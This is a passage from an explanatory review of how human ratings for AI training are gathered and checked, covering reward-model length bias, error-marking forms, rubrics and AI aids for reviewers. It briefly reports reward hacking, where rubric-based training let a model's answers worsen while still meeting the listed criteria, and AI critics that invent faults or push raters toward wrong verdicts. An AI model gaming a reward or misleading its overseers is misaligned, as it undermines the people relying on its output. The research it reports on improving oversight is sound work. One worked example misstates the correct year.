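All three methods almost eliminated the preference for format. DIR did best on the harder parts of RewardBench, although it lost five points on easy chat. Its advantage may be overstated because it started from the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The other rows in the comparison by Li and colleagues exactly match the figures in *From Lists to Emojis*, whose reward models started from Llama 3 8B.

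It is also easier for a reward model to ignore a list when two answers are otherwise identical than when the worse answer has the list and the better one is plain. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from RM-Bench, another test of reward models, in which many models did little better than chance when style favoured the worse answer.

Length bias is harder to correct than bold-text bias because length is more closely tied to content. On RM-Bench, DIR reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.533 to 0.468. The direction of the bias can also vary by task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer mathematical solutions markedly lower scores, so a general penalty on length would worsen that bias.

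Li and colleagues also trained language models with DIR, their length-corrected reward model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.0% with an ordinary reward model and to 55.9% with DIR. A second model's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 52.9% and 52.5%, respectively, so the length correction added to the gain in only one of the two models. Brief training is unlikely to teach a model so many new facts, so much of Llama's improvement may come from a change in how it answered the questions.

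A cruder correction can reduce accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted points for every token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without the penalty left both accuracy and confidence unchanged.

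Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedges take up space, so a penalty on length discourages them and makes the model sound surer. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work towards a correct answer. The two-part reward produces a similar result if *V* stands for length and longer answers tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5. Reducing the weight on length from 0.8 to zero cuts the gain in accuracy from 0.6 to 0.2. A penalty that lowers the weight to −0.6 turns the gain into a loss of 0.1.

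Developers usually test a correction for reward-model bias by running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from this test can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers true quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Training changes which answers a model gives, and the new answers may combine length, confidence and accuracy in ways that the test set doesn't. Developers therefore have to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to choose among a model's answers, and then measure several properties of the results. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it worked, and none of the studies measured whether the trained model became more confident.

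## Asking raters about one kind of error at a time

Corrections to a reward model apply to judgements raters have already made. Developers can also change the rating task, asking raters to report particular kinds of error instead of choosing the better answer overall.

Suppose a user asks who built the Suez Canal, when it opened and how long the work took, and a model replies:

Ferdinand de Lesseps's company built the Suez Canal, which joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. It opened in 1869, and many ships use it today.

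This answer gives the wrong year for the canal's opening (it was 1869), has "uses" where it should have "use", and leaves out the ten years of building work. A rater could see it on any of four forms.

A rater making an overall choice picks the better of two answers. She can look at whatever she likes and may need only a minute or two, but the developer doesn't learn which faults she noticed.

A rater can score accuracy, helpfulness and language on separate scales, which adds little work unless she also looks things up. A low accuracy score shows that something seemed false to her, but not which part of the answer. She can also base that score on how the answer sounds.

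When asked to mark passages, the rater highlights "1867" as a serious factual error and "uses" as a minor grammatical one, so the developer learns where each error is. She has to read every sentence, which takes longer, and she can still miss a wrong date that looks plausible. The missing ten years are awkward to mark because there are no words to highlight.

**A list of claims.** Someone first splits the answer into four statements: the company built the canal, the canal joins the two seas, it opened in 1867, and many ships use it. The rater then looks up each one. Three are true, so the answer scores 75%. This method is slow and expensive, and it doesn't catch the grammatical slip or the missing ten years.

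### Deliberately flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how people make an overall choice between answers with known faults. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each in 12 ways. Six answers were about 100 words long: a correct one, three with increasingly numerous or severe factual errors, and two in the imperfect English of learners, one advanced and one intermediate. The other six followed the same pattern in about 50 words. Wu and Aji reviewed all the answers and edited any that lacked the intended faults.

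The study paired every answer with every other answer to the same question, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 crowd workers, who had to wait 20 seconds before voting, and two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the study calls experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everyone starts at 1,000. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

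| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated answers with several major factual errors higher than correct answers half as long, and about the same as correct answers with bad grammar. Even against a correct answer of the same length, an answer with major errors had an expected score of 41%.

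The paper's summary presents this as a general bias, but the experts rated answers with major factual errors well below both short answers and answers with bad grammar. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so a small gap such as 1,029 against 1,024 means nothing. The 270-point gap between correct answers and those with major errors is harder to dismiss as chance. The AI judges fell in between. Both preferred answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, and answers with major errors to those with bad grammar.

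Preferring a fuller answer with a trivial mistake is sometimes reasonable. But the effort of checking can't fully explain the crowd's votes, because some of the major errors were so absurd that a reader could doubt them without searching. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

### What separate scales changed

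Wu and Aji then had judges compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helped GPT-4, which had rated answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones in its overall choices. On accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher, at 1,158 against 993. The crowd workers hardly improved, rating short correct answers at 963 on accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955.

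GPT-4 answered each of the three questions in a separate query, without access to its other answers. Crowd workers answered all three on one form, so they could pick a favourite and choose it every time.

GPT-4 also showed some halo effect, even with separate queries. It rated the language of correct answers at 1,415 and that of answers with several major factual errors at 995, although both were supposed to be in good English. The language scale also covered clarity and coherence, which absurd advice may have reduced.

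A question about accuracy can make raters more suspicious, but they still need a way to confirm the error. In the earlier hypothetical example, 12% of raters doubted a false date and 75% of those could confirm the error, so 9% of all raters caught it. If a separate question about accuracy doubles the share who doubt the date, the catch rate rises to 18%. But if raters have no time to search, and only 10% of the doubters already know the right year, the same question raises the catch rate from 1.2% to 2.4%.

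### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have long used more demanding forms. The best known is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which was developed in two European research projects. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for comparing translation systems. Raters see the original beside the translation and highlight up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. They give each error a severity and a type, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology.

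| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Suppose a translated sentence gives 1867 where the original has 1869, contains one awkward phrase and lacks a comma. The wrong year is a major error and adds 5 points, the awkward phrase adds 1 and the missing comma adds 0.1, so the sentence scores 6.1, where zero is perfect. If one of three raters overlooks the year, her score is 1.1 and the average falls to 4.4. In the average, an error that some raters miss can therefore look the same as a less serious error that they all catch.

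Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of the systems with a clear separation between them. This weight makes accuracy errors count for more than fluency errors on average, because raters classed 24% of accuracy errors in the German translations as major, compared with under 2% of fluency errors. It doesn't measure how much a mistranslation harms a reader.

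The 2021 study compared this method with simpler ratings of the same English-to-German and Chinese-to-English news translations. Each text had ten versions, some by people and the rest by machines. Professional translators marked errors, while a separate group of professionals and a group of crowd workers only scored each segment from 0 to 6.

The professionals who marked errors ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers put one of the human German translations fifth, and one of the human English translations seventh. The official ratings from WMT, the annual translation competition that supplied the texts, had placed both of them last. (Researchers and translators had given the official German ratings, so crowd workers weren't responsible for all the odd results.)

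However, the professionals who gave only a score from 0 to 6 also ranked every human translation above the machine translations, so much of the improvement seems to come from the raters' skill rather than from marking errors. Freitag and colleagues still prefer MQM for systems of similar quality. They use it as the standard for judging the other methods, so those comparisons can't show that MQM itself is right.

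### Cheaper marking and slower marking

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) simplified the task by dropping error types. Annotators highlight each faulty passage, using a special tag for omissions, mark it as minor or major, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. This took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and didn't require raters with MQM training, who can cost twice as much. For about 95% of pairs of translation systems, both methods agreed with an earlier, more careful MQM campaign about which system was better.

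To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words. In one example, somebody postponed a meeting "squirrels tense". MQM raters marked 76% of these planted errors, while annotators using the simpler method marked only 56%. Yet annotators using the simpler method scored the damaged version lower 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM raters. The annotators often noticed that something was wrong without marking it. This matters little when the goal is to rank systems, but it matters a lot to anyone who needs to find the errors. Even 76% is low for errors as obvious as random words, and a wrong year would be much harder to spot.

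*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a later study by Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), took the opposite approach. It gave 13 professional translators a more detailed form, with ten main types of error, five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The translators assessed eight Russian translations of 497 English segments, without time pressure. The researchers also gave their in-house evaluators a form almost identical to WMT's. These evaluators spoke both languages well but weren't required to have translation experience.

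| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators, similar form | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, detailed form | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators marked about five times as many errors as WMT's annotators on nearly the same form, so the choice of raters and the time they spent apparently mattered more than the form. Increasing the time from 2.5 to 6.3 minutes added only 1.3 marked errors per segment. Nobody established how many of the marks were correct, and some may have been matters of taste. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose translation system was one of the eight, but it came only fifth in the translators' overall scores.

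Even trained professionals miss many errors in one pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), raters who reviewed their own error marks deleted about a tenth of them and added 30% more in one language pair and 41% more in another. Those who reviewed someone else's marks added 55% to 59% more.

But existing marks can also mislead reviewers. When Riley and colleagues added false marks to passages that no rater had faulted, reviewers left 13% of the false marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one reviewer accepted 79%. AI-generated marks could also mislead reviewers, although Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) found in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that these marks cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31.

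Annotators can also save time by marking several translations of one text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, found that showing three at once cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two people's scores from 20 to 17 points. But annotators marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. At the original time per marked error, 1.5 errors would have taken about 61 seconds, so the drop in marks could account for roughly 70% of the time saved. The study can't show whether the missing marks were real errors or false alarms.

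### Rewards for individual sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a question-answering model using errors that workers marked in answers. Workers saw a question, an answer, and reference passages containing the information needed to answer the question. They marked phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts, and noted any missing information. They could check a fact, such as a date, against the passages instead of searching for evidence.

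Marking one answer in detail took workers about six minutes, roughly as long as they took to compare four answers to the same question. For the same money, a developer could therefore get detailed marks on one answer or six pairwise comparisons among four. Wu and colleagues report better agreement on each kind of mark than on the comparisons, because the marks were defined more concretely.

They trained one reward model for each kind of error. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the total reward for an answer is

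$$R=\sum_k w_k\sum_j R_k(j)$$

where $R_k(j)$ is the reward for error type *k* in part *j* of the answer, and $w_k$ is that type's weight. The factuality model gives each sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one, with a weight of 0.5. If it judges the canal answer correctly, the first sentence earns 0.5 and the second, which has the wrong date, loses 0.5. An ordinary reward model's score wouldn't show which sentence was at fault.

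Human evaluators found fewer factual errors after this training than after ordinary preference training, but their overall preferences were less clear. Over 200 questions, they preferred the newly trained model's answers 61 times and the other model's 49 times, and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce that gap.

Changing the weights also had side effects. When the researchers removed the factuality reward, the model tended to answer without drawing on the passages and made up many more facts, but its relevance score rose. With separate rewards, a developer can see such a trade-off and adjust for it, but still has to decide how much weight to give each quality.

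### Checking every claim

A single sentence can contain both true and false information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers therefore scored individual claims. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. One group of workers split each biography into short statements, starting from a draft list by InstructGPT, and another group compared every relevant statement with Wikipedia. The score is

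$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of supported claims in } y}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Two workers gave the same label to 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. Biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost $4 each to annotate, which pays for about 10 to 16 minutes of work at the workers' rates of $15 to $25 an hour.

All three systems were less accurate towards the end of a biography, and raters in the blurred-text experiment skipped more words towards the end of an answer. Ordinary reading is therefore least thorough where errors are most common, at least in biographies. When raters work through a list of claims, they judge the last claim separately, just as they do the first.

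Raters who label every claim may not check each one. The checkers in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) labelled about 21 claims per paragraph in three to five minutes, or 9 to 14 seconds each. That is too little time to search separately for each claim, although one encyclopaedia article can settle many claims about the same person. Their agreement was 74% to 85%, lower than in the earlier study.

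The score also ignores how much an answer covers, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. A model that replies only "The Suez Canal is in Egypt" scores 100%. And it weights every claim equally, so a wrong opening date lowers the score as much as a wrong minor detail, even if the user asked for the date.

### Rubrics written in advance

A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert or a model writes for a particular request, usually with points for each. For the question about the canal, the criteria might be that the answer names de Lesseps, gives 1869 as the opening year and says the work took about ten years. With a rubric, unlike a list of claims, raters can penalise an omission. A rubric can also supply evidence, since its author looks up the date once and raters can then check any number of answers without already knowing the date or searching for it.

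Experts still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians for HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged criteria met 77% of the time, and two physicians voting at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Corrected for chance with the formula used for Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was only about 0.36.

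Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. They disagreed more often when the patient's request was ambiguous or lacked context, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Most of the criteria also required them to judge what a good answer should do. Physicians would probably agree more often about whether an answer gives a particular date.

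Yes-or-no criteria can help AI graders agree with people. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing general principles with such criteria raised an AI grader's agreement with six experts from 0.43 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The paper was testing its own method.

A rubric's main weakness is that its author has to anticipate the errors. The canal has no locks, but if the answer adds that ships pass through 12 of them, the score stays the same because no criterion covers the claim. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting one medical error at a time in otherwise unchanged answers. AI graders scored both versions on three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and the scores often didn't change. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

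The planted errors were usually serious. Clinicians reviewed 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A human grader who spotted a dangerous dose that the rubric doesn't mention would have nowhere to record it if she followed the rubric strictly.

Criteria about specific facts did the most to distinguish correct answers from false ones. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria from detailed rubrics. Among the pairs hardest to tell apart, the share with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

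Rubric writers can also overlook things the user obviously wants. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. The rubric checks only that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged, so two attempts get the same score even though only one has totals that update when someone edits the figures.

A criterion may itself be wrong. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found errors in three of 45 rubrics that finance experts had written. One gave Tesla's third-quarter sales as its fourth-quarter sales, so a grader who trusted it would have marked the right figure wrong. One of the three analysts who reviewed the other two faulty rubrics did not comment on the wrong values.

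A rubric can also assign the wrong number of points to a requirement. If the correct date is worth one point and a clear layout is worth four, an answer with the wrong date can still score 80%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential requirements. But GPT-5.5, standing in for a panel of experts, decided which requirements were essential. The result therefore shows that the model's judgments differed from those of the experts who wrote the rubrics, and those experts may have been right.

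Gaps in a rubric matter more when developers use it for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's medical answers before and after it was trained with a rubric. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the new answers on 85.8% of prompts, while AI judges without it preferred the old ones on 78.4%. The paper attributes this disagreement to the rubric not covering precision, relevance or concision, so a model's answers can get worse in these ways while meeting the listed criteria. It would be useful to know which answers physicians preferred.

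### Comparing the forms

The studies used different tasks, so the times and agreement figures below are only a rough guide.

| Form | Faults it can record | Time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | Any, but without naming them | About 2 minutes a pair for Wu and Aji's experts | Alpha of 0.25 in the blurred-text experiment |
| Separate scales | Those with a scale | Probably little more | Depends on the scale |
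| Marked passages | Any visible fault, but omissions poorly | 34 seconds to 6 minutes a segment | About 30% of MQM marks overlapped when the same raters repeated the task |
| List of claims | False claims | 3 to 16 minutes an answer | 74–96% of claims |
| Rubric | Whatever its author listed | Writing time, then one verdict per criterion | 77.5% of cases in HealthBench |

Raters seem to be more consistent when they judge smaller units of text. *LongEval* (2023) found that people agreed more when judging short pieces of a long summary than when judging the whole summary. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in much the same order, so a developer who only wants a ranking may not need piece-by-piece judgments.

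Raters still struggle with omissions at any level of detail. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people often disagreed about where something was missing from a translation, even with the original beside it. Someone reading an ordinary answer has no original to compare it with, which is a good reason to list the required content in advance.

None of these studies compared how well the forms resist the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues' mismatched-answer test showed that separate scales offer weak protection. Marking passages should help when a rater dislikes an answer, because she has to find particular words to blame. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this kept their raters from penalising unusual but correct translations. But a rater who likes an answer can still leave "1867" unmarked. A list of claims should help in both cases, because she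 has to judge the date whatever she thinks of the answer.

Researchers could compare the forms by repeating the mismatched-answer test with each one. On the most resistant form, raters would report the same number of factual errors whether or not the answer fits the request.

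## Using AI help to point reviewers at errors

Raters who judge one kind of error at a time still have to find the evidence themselves. An AI assistant can find some of it for them, but what it shows them also changes where they look. Suppose a reviewer is checking the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1867.

| Help | What she sees | Where it sends her attention | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
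| Answer | "Inaccurate" | To the verdict, which she can accept without reading further | She may copy a wrong verdict |
| Critique | "It opened in 1869", beside the sentence | To the fault it describes | It may invent a fault or omit a worse one |
| Highlight | "1867" in yellow | To the marked words | She may trust everything unmarked |
| Evidence | A line from an encyclopaedia with the date | To comparing the claim with the source | The source may be wrong or beside the point |

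Highlights and critiques mainly make a reviewer more likely to read and doubt a claim, while evidence makes it easier to settle a doubt. A bare answer lets the reviewer skip reading, doubting and checking the claim. Most tools combine several kinds of help, so it is often hard to tell which one affected the result.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the parts of AI help separately. They asked paid raters whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

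The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was correct on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Human judgement is most useful on these sentences, where the AI's advice is worst.

The researchers then showed nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and gave a tenth group no help. On the 280 hard sentences, only search results with selected quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, clearly raised accuracy. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this display were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

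Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did better when the fact-checker was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. Neither did a "debate" display with one argument for each verdict, perhaps because it contained twice as much text as any other display and raters ignored it.

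A verdict can be wrong even when the quotations are right. The fact-checker may have found the right page about the canal and misread it, in which case a rater who sees only the page can still reach the right answer.

Jain and colleagues also combined the AI's verdicts with the raters', using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority vote otherwise. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is small because the raters decided only 15% of the sentences. With raters who had seen the quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

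Some of that last gain may have come from practice. The unaided votes came from the first round of the experiment, while people from earlier rounds could take part in the round with quotations. In a later round, unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations then no longer made a clear difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy on the hard sentences. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

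### How an average hides lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking cultural facts, spotting deceptive messages and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions.

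In one condition, raters worked without assistance. In the second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with candidate answers, and 64.5% with subtasks. On average, the help made little difference.

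To see what changed, Shi and colleagues split the items by whether the model, answering alone, had been right. Let *A* be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let *H* be the same for the human majority. The two conditional accuracies are

$$q_1=P(H=1\mid A=1),\qquad q_0=P(H=1\mid A=0)$$

The first is how often people are right when the model is right, and the second is how often they are right when it is wrong. Overall human accuracy is their weighted average:

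$$P(H=1)=P(A=1)\,q_1+P(A=0)\,q_0$$

The table shows all three as percentages. The $q_1$ column follows from the published figures and this formula.

| Help, and the model used to split the items | Overall | Model right ($q_1$) | Model wrong ($q_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, Sonnet | 62.5 | 76 | 36.7 |
| Candidate answers, Sonnet | 61.7 | 84 | 20.6 |
| None, Gemini | 62.5 | 78 | 36.2 |
| Subtasks, Gemini | 64.5 | 89 | 21.8 |

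Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 of the 3,957 items. Unaided raters got about 500 of these right, while raters who saw candidate answers got about 280 right, roughly 220 fewer. On the 2,580 or so items that Sonnet got right, the assisted raters got about 190 more right than the unaided raters. Overall accuracy therefore fell by only about 30 items, or 0.8 percentage points, even though the assisted raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

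These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random. Within each dataset, different people worked in each condition, and some conditions had only a few raters. For example, eleven people made all the unaided judgements about the household robot. The researchers also don't know who searched the web. Part of the drop could therefore come from differences between the groups.

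The split is also imperfect because it is based on the model's standalone answers rather than the advice each rater saw. On two factual datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. On one of these, candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the advice was worse than the model's standalone answers. On a dataset about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

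One item suggests how the help misled people. A trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager it had considered the tips. The correct label was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters chose it. Sonnet offered that answer too, but also argued that the agent was hiding the real basis for the trade, and all three assisted raters called the message deceptive. On this dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked one of Sonnet's candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time.

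Subtasks could mislead raters even when the model had the right answer. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from gaps between birth years, but showed raters only intermediate questions. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director. On the cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

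### Choosing between the person and the model

Even if people and a model are about equally accurate, combining them can help when they make different mistakes. Unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect router, which always picks whichever source is right, would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Sending every item to people would correct the 12.7% but introduce errors on the 15.5%, so accuracy would be the raters' own 62.5%.

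Showing people candidate answers lowers the score a perfect router could reach to 72.4%, because people then correct Sonnet on only about 7.1% of all items.

Real routers don't have access to the correct answers, so they rely on signals such as how often a model repeats its answer. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they kept the routing rule that scored best on the test results. Even with this advantage, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better, although some routers improved on both.

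The main difficulty was that confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer by Sonnet at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. On the unsafe robot tasks, a router that compared the consistency of the two sources missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time and ties went to the model.

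A logistic regression router had the opposite problem. It sent 83 more items to people than the simple comparison did, which fixed 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones.

Routing worked better in the earlier fact-checking study, where the AI's confidence was well calibrated and people were clearly better than the AI on the low-confidence sentences. That study also covered a single task, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on training items from several datasets and tested them on new items, including items from two datasets not used in fitting.

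### Cited recommendations on court filings

An assistant that gives both a verdict and evidence did much better in a trial of legal review. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt-collection case, a court can grant a default judgment, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case, with files averaging 55 pages.

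The researchers' AI assistant finds relevant pages, copies out quotations and tables, and keeps only the ones it can find in the original file. It then recommends a decision on whether each requirement is met, with links to the passages it cites. A reviewer can open a cited page and check, for instance, whether the date of the last payment matches the date in the complaint.

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The assistant raised average accuracy on the requirements by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. On one requirement, the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, accuracy rose from 86% to 95%.

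Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For the requirement about the last payment, 32 of the 204 cases in each group had a defect. The published rates imply that unaided students caught 29 of the defects and wrongly rejected about 42 sound cases, while students with the assistant caught 31 and wrongly rejected about 23. The assistant may have helped students find evidence that they would otherwise have reported as missing.

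Few cases had serious defects, so the study provides less evidence about catching them. Unaided students rejected 8 of the 11 cases with defects that should have prevented judgment, and assisted students rejected 9. The improvement was larger for claims that asked for too much money, from 11 of 18 caught to 17. For the debtor's address, the catch rate fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of only one case.

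Students sometimes followed the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although these differences were not statistically clear. The citations may have made the assistant's errors easy to find, but every assisted student received citations, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

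### Critiques of code

A critique is more specific than a verdict because it identifies what is wrong and where. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes the lines it flags and comments on each. In one example, it flags a check that was meant to keep users inside a safe folder but would also accept another folder with a similar name.

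To create training material, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They tried to add bugs that an existing AI critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the added bugs were, this was much easier than judging critiques of code with unknown bugs.

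CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone, even though the contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on it. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python but often didn't know a particular software library. On code with natural errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time, though these errors were relatively easy to find, since a person had already found them.

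The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques covered more real problems but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues managed this trade-off by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of highlighted passages}$$

A larger λ favours critiques with more highlights, which makes missed bugs less likely and false alarms more likely.

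Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's comments and edit them. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own, so CriticGPT's comments largely determined which lines the teams discussed. Filtering the comments works well against invented bugs, but a bug that CriticGPT misses may get little attention.

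The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that human raters had called flawless. Most of those examples weren't code, so a critic can be useful outside the task it was trained on.

### Highlights and warnings

AI highlighting can save readers time without giving them a verdict. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting leaves the original text in place, so readers can still notice what surrounds the highlighted words.

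Highlights can also mark uncertainty instead of useful passages, such as by shading "1867" because the model isn't sure of it. But models are often highly confident in their wrong answers, so the shading may miss important errors, and readers may assume the unshaded text has been checked.

Suppose readers normally doubt 20% of false claims. With highlighting, they doubt 60% of the false claims that are shaded but only 5% of those that aren't. If the shading covers a share *h* of the false claims, readers doubt

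$$0.60h+0.05(1-h)$$

of them. This exceeds 20% only if *h* is above 27%. If the shading covers just a tenth of the false claims, readers doubt 10.5% of them, about half as many as without any highlighting.

Jain and colleagues tested a confidence score for the whole sentence instead of shading on particular words. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with the confidence score were misled, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and was low on those sentences. Raters who saw only the verdict were not clearly misled.

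*Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an editing tool that warns a writer when a suggested edit risks adding inaccurate information, helps her verify that information, and tracks AI-written text so that someone can audit it later. If an edit adds a canal's opening date, for example, the writer can check the date before accepting the edit, and an auditor can check it again afterwards. Two usability studies, including one on customising emails, supported this approach. A writer in a hurry may dismiss a warning, and the audit can catch the resulting error only if someone has time to do it.

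### Catching the assistant's own mistakes

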